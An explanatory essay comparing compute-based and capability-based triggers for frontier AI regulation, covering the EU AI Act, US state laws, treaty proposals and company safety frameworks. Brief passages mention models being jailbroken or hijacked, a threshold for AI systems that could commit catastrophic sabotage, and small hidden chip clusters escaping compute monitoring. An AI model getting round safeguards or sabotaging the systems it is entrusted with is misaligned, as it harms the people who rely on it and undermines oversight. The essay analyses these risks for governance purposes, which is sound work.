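# Capability stages versus continuous measures as triggers for AI regulation

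## What makes a regulatory trigger discrete or continuous?

A regulatory trigger is the condition that brings a duty into force. Most fields of law have them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) gives the example of American banks, which come under closer watch by the Federal Reserve if they have $250 billion or more in assets. Rules for advanced AI also need triggers, since few people would want a spelling checker to undergo the same safety tests as a system that can break into computer networks. Some triggers take effect when a system reaches a named stage, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that equals people at almost all mental work) or the "High" level in a company's own safety policy. Others depend on a number, such as the amount of computation used to train the system.

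Suppose a company plans to build a large language model called Larch. It books the computer chips in January. By June it has a first version that predicts text well, and by September it has a finished version that writes software and answers hard questions in biology. It starts selling Larch in November, and twenty million people use it by the following spring. A regulator must decide when to start paying attention. Nobody knows in January what Larch will be able to do. Waiting until spring would give the regulator much more information, but if Larch can help someone make a weapon, it will already have been on sale for months.

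Whatever date the regulator picks, the rule needs something to measure, such as the computing work behind Larch, and a threshold on that scale. It also needs an obligation for developers who cross the threshold, such as testing for dangerous abilities and reporting the results. The measure will nearly always be a proxy for the danger that worries the regulator, because the regulator can't measure that danger directly.

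Bommasani and colleagues sort possible triggers into facts about the developer (its headcount), the resources used to build the model (its computing work), the model itself (its test results) and its impact (its number of users). These facts become known at different times. Larch's maker can estimate the computing work in January, but has no test results on the finished model until September and no user numbers until after the launch. This timing limits which duties a trigger can impose, because a developer who learns only after release that a law applies can hardly choose the training data more carefully at that point.

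### What the numbers measure

Developers train a model like Larch in stages. The first, and traditionally the largest, is pretraining, in which the model's internal numbers, called parameters, are adjusted over an enormous body of text to make it better at predicting what comes next. Much of the training that follows is now reinforcement learning, in which the developer sets the model tasks, scores its attempts, and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Using the trained model, which engineers call inference, also takes computing work, and doing more of that work on a question can often produce a better answer.

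Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps in training. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication, more or less. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as much, not slightly more. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its listed speed. At that rate 10^25 FLOP is about a year's work for a thousand chips. (FLOP per second is a different thing. It describes how fast a chip runs, as a speedometer does, where training compute is more like the distance on the odometer.)

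Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text that it did not see in training. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln *p* over the whole text, so lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of about 0.69; at 0.9, the loss would be about 0.11. Perplexity expresses the same information as *e* raised to the power of the loss. In the first example it is 2, equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

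In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wants developers to adopt pretraining loss as a common measure for shared safety standards, and publishes the company's own figures as a start. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines those figures, which cover 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The series clearly shows this change of pace, but not which tasks the newer models have learnt to do.

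Testers produce an evaluation score by giving a model a set of problems and counting how many it solves, or by combining many such tests into a single capability index. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, scores 136.64, and its o1, released three months later, scores 142.67. These scores are estimates, and the 90% interval for o1-mini runs from 132.97 to 138.02. A legal threshold of 137 would fall inside that interval, so nobody could say with confidence whether o1-mini was above or below it. A threshold of 140 would clearly separate the two models. Regulators who set a threshold on a score therefore have to consider how uncertain the scores are as well as where to put the threshold.

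What a measure captures depends on the stage of development it comes from. Loss describes the model before reinforcement learning. Compute can include that later training or leave it out. Suppose Larch takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain and another 2 × 10^24 in reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, partly because the research linking compute to performance is based on it, and this leaves Larch under 10^25. A recital of the EU's AI Act favours counting all compute used to enhance the model before deployment, which puts Larch over. The choice matters more now than when Heim and Koessler wrote, because fine-tuning then usually added only around 1% to the total. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the growth rate of the best index score nearly doubled in April 2024, which roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and more reinforcement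 learning. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI in use, found that all existing compute regimes use training compute as their trigger and none use inference compute.

### The measure and the consequence

Designing a regulatory trigger involves two choices, each of which can be discrete or continuous. The first is what to measure, which can be a named stage that a system has either reached or not, or a quantity that can take any value along a scale. The second is how duties follow from the measure. They can begin all at once, arrive in several steps, or increase continuously as the measure rises. People often conflate these choices when they call a compute rule "continuous" and a capability level "discrete".

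The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Compute is a continuous measure, but the threshold makes the trigger discrete. A model trained with 10.1 × 10^24 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk and one trained with 9.9 × 10^24 is not, though no engineer would expect to notice the difference between them.

Company safety policies use named stages, described largely in words, but the evidence that a model has reached one is mostly a matter of degree. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define capability thresholds that bring in stronger security and deployment controls. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that deals with AI automating research. It found heavy reliance on internal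 test suites and on monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. Company staff have to turn this kind of evidence into a yes or no, so there is still a cut-off, but it depends on their judgement and is harder for outsiders to see than a number in a statute.

A rule can also have more than one step. In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits on AI capability, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). With enough small steps, such a rule would be hard to distinguish from a continuous one.

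The clearest example of a truly continuous trigger is a proposal modelled on bank regulation, which requires banks to hold more capital against riskier assets. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, would multiply a model's effective training compute by one factor for its autonomy and another for its reach, then require isolation, testing and audits in proportion to the result. Mehta proposes this as a voluntary pilot and includes a discrete trigger as well, under which controls tighten immediately if a model crosses a pre-declared threshold on a test for dangerous capabilities.

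| | Duties begin in one or more steps | Duties rise along a slope |
|---|---|---|
| **Named stage** | Company capability levels, such as "High" in OpenAI's framework | No real example |
| **Quantity** | The EU AI Act's presumption at 10^25 FLOP | No AI law; Mehta's proposal only |

The top right cell is empty because a stage is either reached or not, so a duty cannot increase with it. A legislature could tax the revenue of any company whose system counted as AGI, and the tax would grow with the revenue, but revenue would then be a second, continuous measure. Logic does not rule out an entry in the bottom right cell, but lawmakers have not created one, so the argument over "continuous" AI regulation is for now mostly about which quantity to set a threshold on, and where to set it.

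### Rules and standards

This distinction overlaps with an older one in legal theory, between rules and standards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) separates them by when a law gets its content. A rule has its content before anyone acts, while a standard gets it afterwards, when a court or agency judges what someone did. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) illustrates this with water pollution. A rule lists the substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard forbids the release of "hazardous substances" and leaves an adjudicator to decide after a release whether the substance was hazardous.

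A FLOP threshold works like a list of banned substances, while a duty that applies to "AGI", with no agreed test for it, works like a ban on "hazardous substances". President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since rescinded, used both kinds of trigger. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that the order described the models it covered in words, including "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security". The order also set a temporary threshold of 10^26 operations for general-purpose models, to apply until the Department of Commerce wrote a better definition.

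A trigger that uses a number is not always a rule, though. An early version of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed, built a standard around a number by covering any model trained on enough compute that one could "reasonably" expect it to perform as well as a 10^26 FLOP model of 2024. Kaplow treats the difference between rules and standards as a matter of degree, which depends on what people know in advance and not on how the law is worded. If everyone expects the adjudicator to follow a particular government study of dangerous chemicals, the vague ban already works much like a list. Similarly, a "High" level is nearly a rule if the company has published the tests and pass marks, and nearly a standard if a committee weighs the evidence at the end. A loss cut-off would be a rule only once somebody had fixed the text used to measure the loss.

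Kaplow argues that rules usually cost more than standards to create but less to interpret and apply. This mostly makes a rule better for Larch, which can work out in January whether a FLOP threshold will cover it and budget for the duties. Under a standard, its lawyers have to guess whether it is covered, and may be wrong in either direction. But whoever writes the rule has to decide today which number will matter in several years, and that kind of knowledge becomes outdated quickly in AI.

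Triggers also differ in who decides what they mean. For Kaplow's standards, an adjudicator decides. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), which compares ways of regulating frontier AI, notes that under regulation by broad principle, the regulated companies interpret the principle and decide how best to comply. Company capability levels give companies even more control, since the same firm writes the level and judges whether its model has reached it. Citing earlier AI policy in New York, Bommasani and colleagues warn that when companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them, many may conclude that it does not.

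### How a line can go wrong

Any regulatory threshold can be overinclusive, catching harmless models, or underinclusive, missing dangerous ones. Heim and Koessler note that a low compute threshold risks the first error and a high one the second. Suppose a model called Larch, trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, is harmless, while Alder, a specialised model trained with a tenth as much compute, is very good at designing pathogens. Any compute threshold low enough to catch Alder also catches Larch. A good biology test would sort them correctly, but only once they had been trained enough to test.

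Compute stands in for capability, and capability stands in for risk, so errors can enter twice. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) concludes that compute is too imperfect a guide to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, want them only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says much the same. These sources disagree less than their titles suggest. How much error a trigger can tolerate depends on the duty attached to it. A false alarm costs Larch's maker almost nothing if it only has to send the regulator a letter, but could cost it a year's revenue if it has to keep Larch off the market.

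Triggers can also fail in three ways once companies know about them and the technology moves on: definitional gaming, cliffs and delay. Definitional gaming means escaping a duty by changing how a model counts without making it any safer. Larch's maker might label its reinforcement learning a separate project, or argue that a system which cannot drive a car is not "general". A cliff is a sudden jump in obligations at the threshold. It can occur even when the threshold is in the right place, because it comes from how duties are tied to the measure rather than from the choice of measure. Obligations that rise gradually with the measure would therefore soften the jump, but a more accurate test would not. Delay means that a duty begins after the danger it was supposed to prevent. This problem is built into triggers tied to user numbers or to a stage that experts will recognise only in hindsight.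 A compute threshold avoids this delay because developers know the figure early, but it can gradually become outdated as better methods let them build a model as capable as Larch with less and less compute.

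## How do laws based on training compute decide who is covered?

The European Union, three American states and South Korea use training compute to decide which developers of advanced AI have special safety duties. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP and the others use 10^26, but this difference matters less than how each law applies its threshold. In the EU, a developer over the threshold can argue that its model should not be covered, and officials can choose to cover a model under it. In California, New York and Illinois, the threshold is part of the definition of who is covered, so developers can dispute little besides the compute calculation.

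### The EU's presumption

The EU's category is the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". *AI Act Documents*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines systemic risk as risk that comes from the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to things like public health and security, and be able to spread at scale to whatever people build on the model.

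According to the text of the Act in Mishcon de Reya's *Classification of General-Purpose AI Models as General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools and benchmarks, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, so the compute threshold serves only as evidence for the first condition.

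Elsewhere the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard rises as the best models improve, but the compute threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP until the Commission changes it. A model that crosses the threshold in 2026 may be far less capable than the most advanced models, which is probably the most natural ground for rebutting the presumption that it has high-impact capabilities.

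The company making Larch, the imaginary model whose training needs 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that it will. This deadline appears in Algolia's *Article 52b*, a copy of a draft, and was kept in the final Act. A company that books its chips in January for a run of that size already knows that the model will meet the condition. With the notification, it can argue that Larch, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the Commission must reject the arguments if it finds them insufficiently substantiated and the company has not shown that the model is free of systemic risk. Larch then stays in the category.

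The best evidence for a rebuttal would be test results, and Larch's maker has none in January. It can point to Larch's design and to the performance of similar models, but the Commission has little reason to accept a forecast from the party that benefits from it.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, using criteria set out in an annex. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and compute first. EY (2025) adds performance and usage. Under the annex, a model is also presumed to have high impact through its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. These provisions make the EU test more flexible than a compute threshold alone,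 but less predictable for a company just under 10^25.

It would probably still miss Alder, the specialised model that is very good at designing pathogens. Designation applies only to general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. If Alder only does biology, this part of the Act doesn't cover it, however much compute was used to train it.

Once a model is in the category, its provider must evaluate it (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which uses the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, still describes both ways into the category.

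Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, providers should count the compute used for pretraining, later training and generating synthetic training data. They can estimate the total either from the model's design or from the chips they used. As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies another's model becomes a provider in its own right if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model of about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a third is roughly 1.3 × 10^25, more than the whole of Larch's training. Very few companies that adapt existing models will come near this.

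### Three American states

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The law has no presumption and no rebuttal. A "foundation model" must have broad training data, general outputs and a wide range of possible tasks, so Alder is not covered here either.

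A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model and intends to use that much compute, even if the total has not yet passed 10^26. The definition refers to compute that the company itself has used or intends to use, so a start-up that takes someone else's finished frontier model and trains it a little more appears not to be covered. Larch, at about a ninth of the threshold, is not covered either, however dangerous it turns out to be. The legislature's findings acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

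SB 53 then adds a second test, based on revenue. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue from outside AI counts, so a new frontier developer owned by a national supermarket chain would be large immediately, while an independent one with $400 million in revenue would not. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at $100 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the increase among changes made to address opposition, along with removing independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

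An ordinary frontier developer has light duties. When it releases a model, it must publish a report with basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It must not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone's life is at imminent risk.

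A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and what protections it applies as a result. The statute therefore starts with a count of arithmetic operations but also requires named capability stages, which the company chooses. Large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model, and normally send the state a quarterly summary of any assessment of risks from using models internally.

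*California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes incident reporting as a duty of large developers. The statute requires it of all frontier developers, but only large ones face the civil penalty of up to $1 million, so the description is close to the law's practical effect.

New York began with a different test but ended up close to California's. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments, which she signed in March 2026. The final version follows California on which models the law covers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations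 (RAISE Act)* (2026). The spending test had one advantage, which was that it measured what a developer could afford. But the price of a FLOP falls over time, so a fixed sum buys more compute each year, and the original test's spending and compute thresholds would have diverged.

Under the New York law, companies that only use, deploy, license, host or build applications on other people's models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). For example, a hospital that uses another company's frontier model to schedule appointments has no duties under the Act.

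Illinois followed in July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the state senate passed it, repeats California's definitions nearly word for word. It adds a yearly audit of large developers by an independent third party. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the audit a new obligation with no analogue in California or New York. A developer that becomes large after the start of 2028 has 90 days to hire an auditor.

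| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compute threshold** | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| **Revenue for the "large" tier** | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| **Deadline for incident reports** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Independent audit** | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| **Highest civil penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
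| **In force** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |

GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the three laws as a set that looks deliberately coordinated, with New York adding an oversight office and Illinois adding audits. This is convenient for a developer, since one calculation determines whether it is covered in all three states, but any mistake in the threshold is also repeated in all three.

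*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. A crude threshold is tolerable while companies' duties are mostly to publish documents, but those duties may expand. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Newsom proposed giving California emergency power to shut down AI, baseline safety standards, mandatory third-party oversight and a cap on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. If these plans used the existing definitions, a threshold that the legislature chose to decide who must publish documents would also decide whose systems the state could shut down. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report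 on carrying out SB 53, still lists which companies the policy should cover among the design choices California faces.

### South Korea, and a rescinded federal order

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 FLOP. Under the decree, coverage also depends on how advanced the technology is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety and basic rights. A Korean developer over the threshold can therefore still fall outside the safety duties, as in the EU, but South Korea has no equivalent of the European Commission's power to impose those duties below the threshold.

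The American federal government had a compute trigger from October 2023 to January 2025, under Executive Order 14110. The order set a general threshold of 10^26 operations and a much lower one, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. The lower threshold is the only government trigger described here that would have covered Alder, whose training took 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. To set it, the drafters had to decide in advance which subject was dangerous enough to need its own threshold. That works for biology, where the training data is distinctive, but it's hard to see how to write a similar rule for models that are good at deception.

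### Working out a model's compute

For a standard language model, people usually estimate training compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP that training takes per parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about 4 more.

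Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters released in 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This is nearly four times the EU threshold and well under half of California's. To reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP with a model of the same size, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens.

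DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, a design called "mixture of experts". The formula should count only those 37 billion, because the other parameters add no arithmetic for that token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, it gives 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds. Someone who used the total number of parameters by mistake would get 6 × 10^25 and conclude that the EU's presumption applied.

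The usual formula leaves out some training compute, and near a threshold the omission can decide whether a model is covered. If Larch has 100 billion parameters and was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens of text, the formula gives 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold of 10^25. This excludes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes attempts, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and then learns from them, at another 6. Doing this for 2.5 trillion tokens takes 8 × 10^11 × 2.5 × 10^12, or 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25 and puts Larch over the threshold.

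Synthetic data can make a bigger difference. If the company used another model with a trillion active parameters to write five trillion tokens of Larch's training text, generating that text alone would take 10^25 FLOP. The EU counts this compute. California's definition mentions the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but not synthetic data, so the same project could have quite different totals under the two laws.

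Other omissions usually matter less. The formula leaves out failed experiments, calculations that engineers repeat to save memory, and most of the work of comparing tokens with each other, which grows when the model trains on very long documents. It also treats all operations alike, although a chip can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Correcting for all of this would not move Llama 3.1 405B across either threshold. Errors of 10 or 20% matter only to developers that are already close to a threshold, and those developers also have the strongest reason to choose a favourable method.

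### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that compute was the most suitable metric available for identifying general-purpose models that deserve oversight. They wrote that compute correlates with capabilities and risks, is quantifiable, can be measured early in a model's life, and can be verified by outsiders.

A regulator can roughly estimate a model's training compute without seeing the model or testing it. Suppose the regulator learns from a data centre's records that a company trained a model on 10,000 H100s, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023, for 100 days. Each chip can do about 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so at full speed the chips could do 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP in that time. Real training runs often reach about 40% of the listed speed, which would give 3.5 × 10^25. The regulator can be confident that the model is over the EU threshold, which the training run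 would reach at only 12% of full speed. The regulator can also be confident that the model is under California's threshold if the company used 16-bit arithmetic. Benchmark scores can't be estimated this way, because someone has to have the model to test it.

Lawmakers valued these practical advantages enough to write them into SB 53. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can determine their status before training begins, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A test of dangerous capabilities does badly on the first criterion. Revenue does well on all three, arguably better than compute, but it doesn't measure anything about the model. The argument for compute therefore rests mostly on its correlation with capability, which changes in how developers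 train models have weakened.

Singer and Phillips-Robins illustrate the difficulty with DeepSeek. In October 2025, outside analysts estimated that only a few models, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, had been trained with more than 10^26 operations. DeepSeek's latest models were not above that threshold, yet the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found them far more vulnerable than similar OpenAI and Anthropic models to hijacking and to jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules). This risk depends heavily on how a developer trains its model and hardly at all on how much compute the training takes. The example doesn't prove that the threshold was in the wrong place, because a vulnerable model won't necessarily cause a catastrophe.

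Heim and Koessler want compute to serve only as a first filter, with evaluations and risk assessments informing the choice of safeguards. They think existing uses of compute thresholds are largely consistent with this. That seems right for California, although revenue rather than an evaluation decides which developers face the heavier duties. The EU relies more on compute, because a provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 operations has all the systemic-risk duties unless it persuades the Commission otherwise. Those duties start with an evaluation, though, so if Larch is harmless, its provider should have fewer risks to reduce.

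### Proposals to forbid training above a limit

Under all these laws, a developer that crosses the threshold may keep training as long as it meets its duties. Some proposed treaties would instead require it to stop. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which specify compute thresholds: *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al.), *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al.), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al.) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre).

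| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Licence or monitoring required above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |

The strictest of these prohibitions sets its compute limit a thousand times lower than the loosest. Scher and colleagues' limit would prohibit training a new model with as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 or even Alder. Al Ramiah and colleagues' limit would rule out Llama but allow DeepSeek-V3. Under the other two proposals, Llama's developer would need a licence and DeepSeek's would not. A gap this large must come from disagreement over how much AI development the world should permit, rather than over how to count compute.

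Scher and colleagues also set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of an existing model, which stops people from getting around the main prohibition by improving models they already have. Miotti and colleagues add a speed limit of 10^19 FLOP per second, and Aguirre adds one of 10^20. A developer would need about 116 days to reach 10^27 FLOP at the higher speed and more than three years at the lower one, which gives inspectors a lot of time to notice.

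Prohibitions depend much more on outsiders being able to check compute, because a government secretly breaking a treaty would hide its chips, whereas a company under SB 53 has an address, a website and staff who might talk. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites and other methods can mostly detect an undisguised facility of about 10,000 H100s, which draws around 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. They note that this figure comes from a single analysis, and that nobody could rule out deliberately hidden facilities of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

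Below that size, detection gets much harder. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container, with cooling units like those on ordinary commercial buildings. Running at 40% of their listed speed, they would pass 10^24 FLOP in about ten months. Enforcing Scher and colleagues' proposal would therefore require tracking very small groups of chips, and its monitoring starts at the equivalent of 16 H100s.

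## How do companies' capability levels trigger safeguards?

The largest AI companies set their own capability levels for triggering safeguards in their safety policies. A typical level is the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and the company promises certain safeguards for any model that reaches it. These policies began as voluntary, but California now requires large developers to publish and follow theirs. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies. Eight include conditions for halting development, and seven cover capability elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do.

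### Three frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of weapons, and the higher one if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones. The third threshold covers AI systems that people rely on so heavily, and give so much access, that the systems could plausibly commit sabotage leading to a catastrophe. Whether a system reaches this threshold depends on how people use it as well as on what it can do. The fourth covers automated research, though for now Anthropic tests only for automated AI research.

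Anthropic will consider the research threshold met in either of two cases. The first is that its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The second is that AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automation. For the second case, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

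Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. Suppose that in a normal year developers triple the compute they use and make their methods three times as efficient, for a combined factor of 9. Two such years give 9 × 9, so doubling the rate produces a factor of 81 in a single year, not 18.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI says a High capability could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while a Critical one could introduce unprecedented new pathways. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI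 must also sufficiently reduce the risks during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. The first version had four levels, from Low to Critical, and also covered persuasion, which OpenAI now handles outside the framework.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) before release. In April 2026, it added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, in some fields. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company uses these to apply proportionate assessment and safeguards when a risk is significant but not yet critical. The same update raised the security standard for misuse risks to protect against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government. Google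 DeepMind (2025) also applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, so they begin more gradually than the main thresholds suggest.

All three companies have a level for AI that does AI research, but they set the threshold at very different degrees of capability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the second version, quotes OpenAI's High level, at which a model's impact is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher" an assistant as capable as a very good mid-career research engineer, relative to those researchers' position in 2024. In February 2025, Google DeepMind described one of its levels as the ability to "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that works on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

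| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Levels** | Four thresholds, with no common scale | High and Critical | Tracked and Critical |
| **Level for AI research** | AI could replace all its researchers, or progress doubles | Every researcher gains the equivalent of a skilled assistant (High) | AI could do the work of any one team (2025 wording) |
| **What follows** | Security projects, logging, alignment tests, outside review | Security controls | A safety case and tighter security |

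OpenAI's High level for self-improvement will probably be reached first, because giving every researcher a good assistant falls far short of being able to replace the researchers. It also has the lightest consequences. The analysis of OpenAI's framework found that reaching High in self-improvement triggers only security controls, and that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical in any field.

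Anthropic has changed its policy the most. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reports that the first version, of September 2023, defined a package of safeguards for each capability level, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that if careful companies pause while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. It still promises to delay development in some cases, for instance if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It has also stopped listing controls for future levels and instead asks for a strong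 argument that the risk is low.

### From a test result to a safeguard

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, which it had never used before. The decision began with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm and how. Anthropic was worried about people with roughly an undergraduate science degree who want to build a biological weapon but lack the expertise. Its policy required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that could significantly help them.

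Nobody can test this directly, so Anthropic used proxies. In one trial, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others could also use Claude. According to the Opus 4 system card (the technical report published with the model), graders gave the plans an average score of 25% without Claude and 63% with Opus 4, about two and a half times as high.

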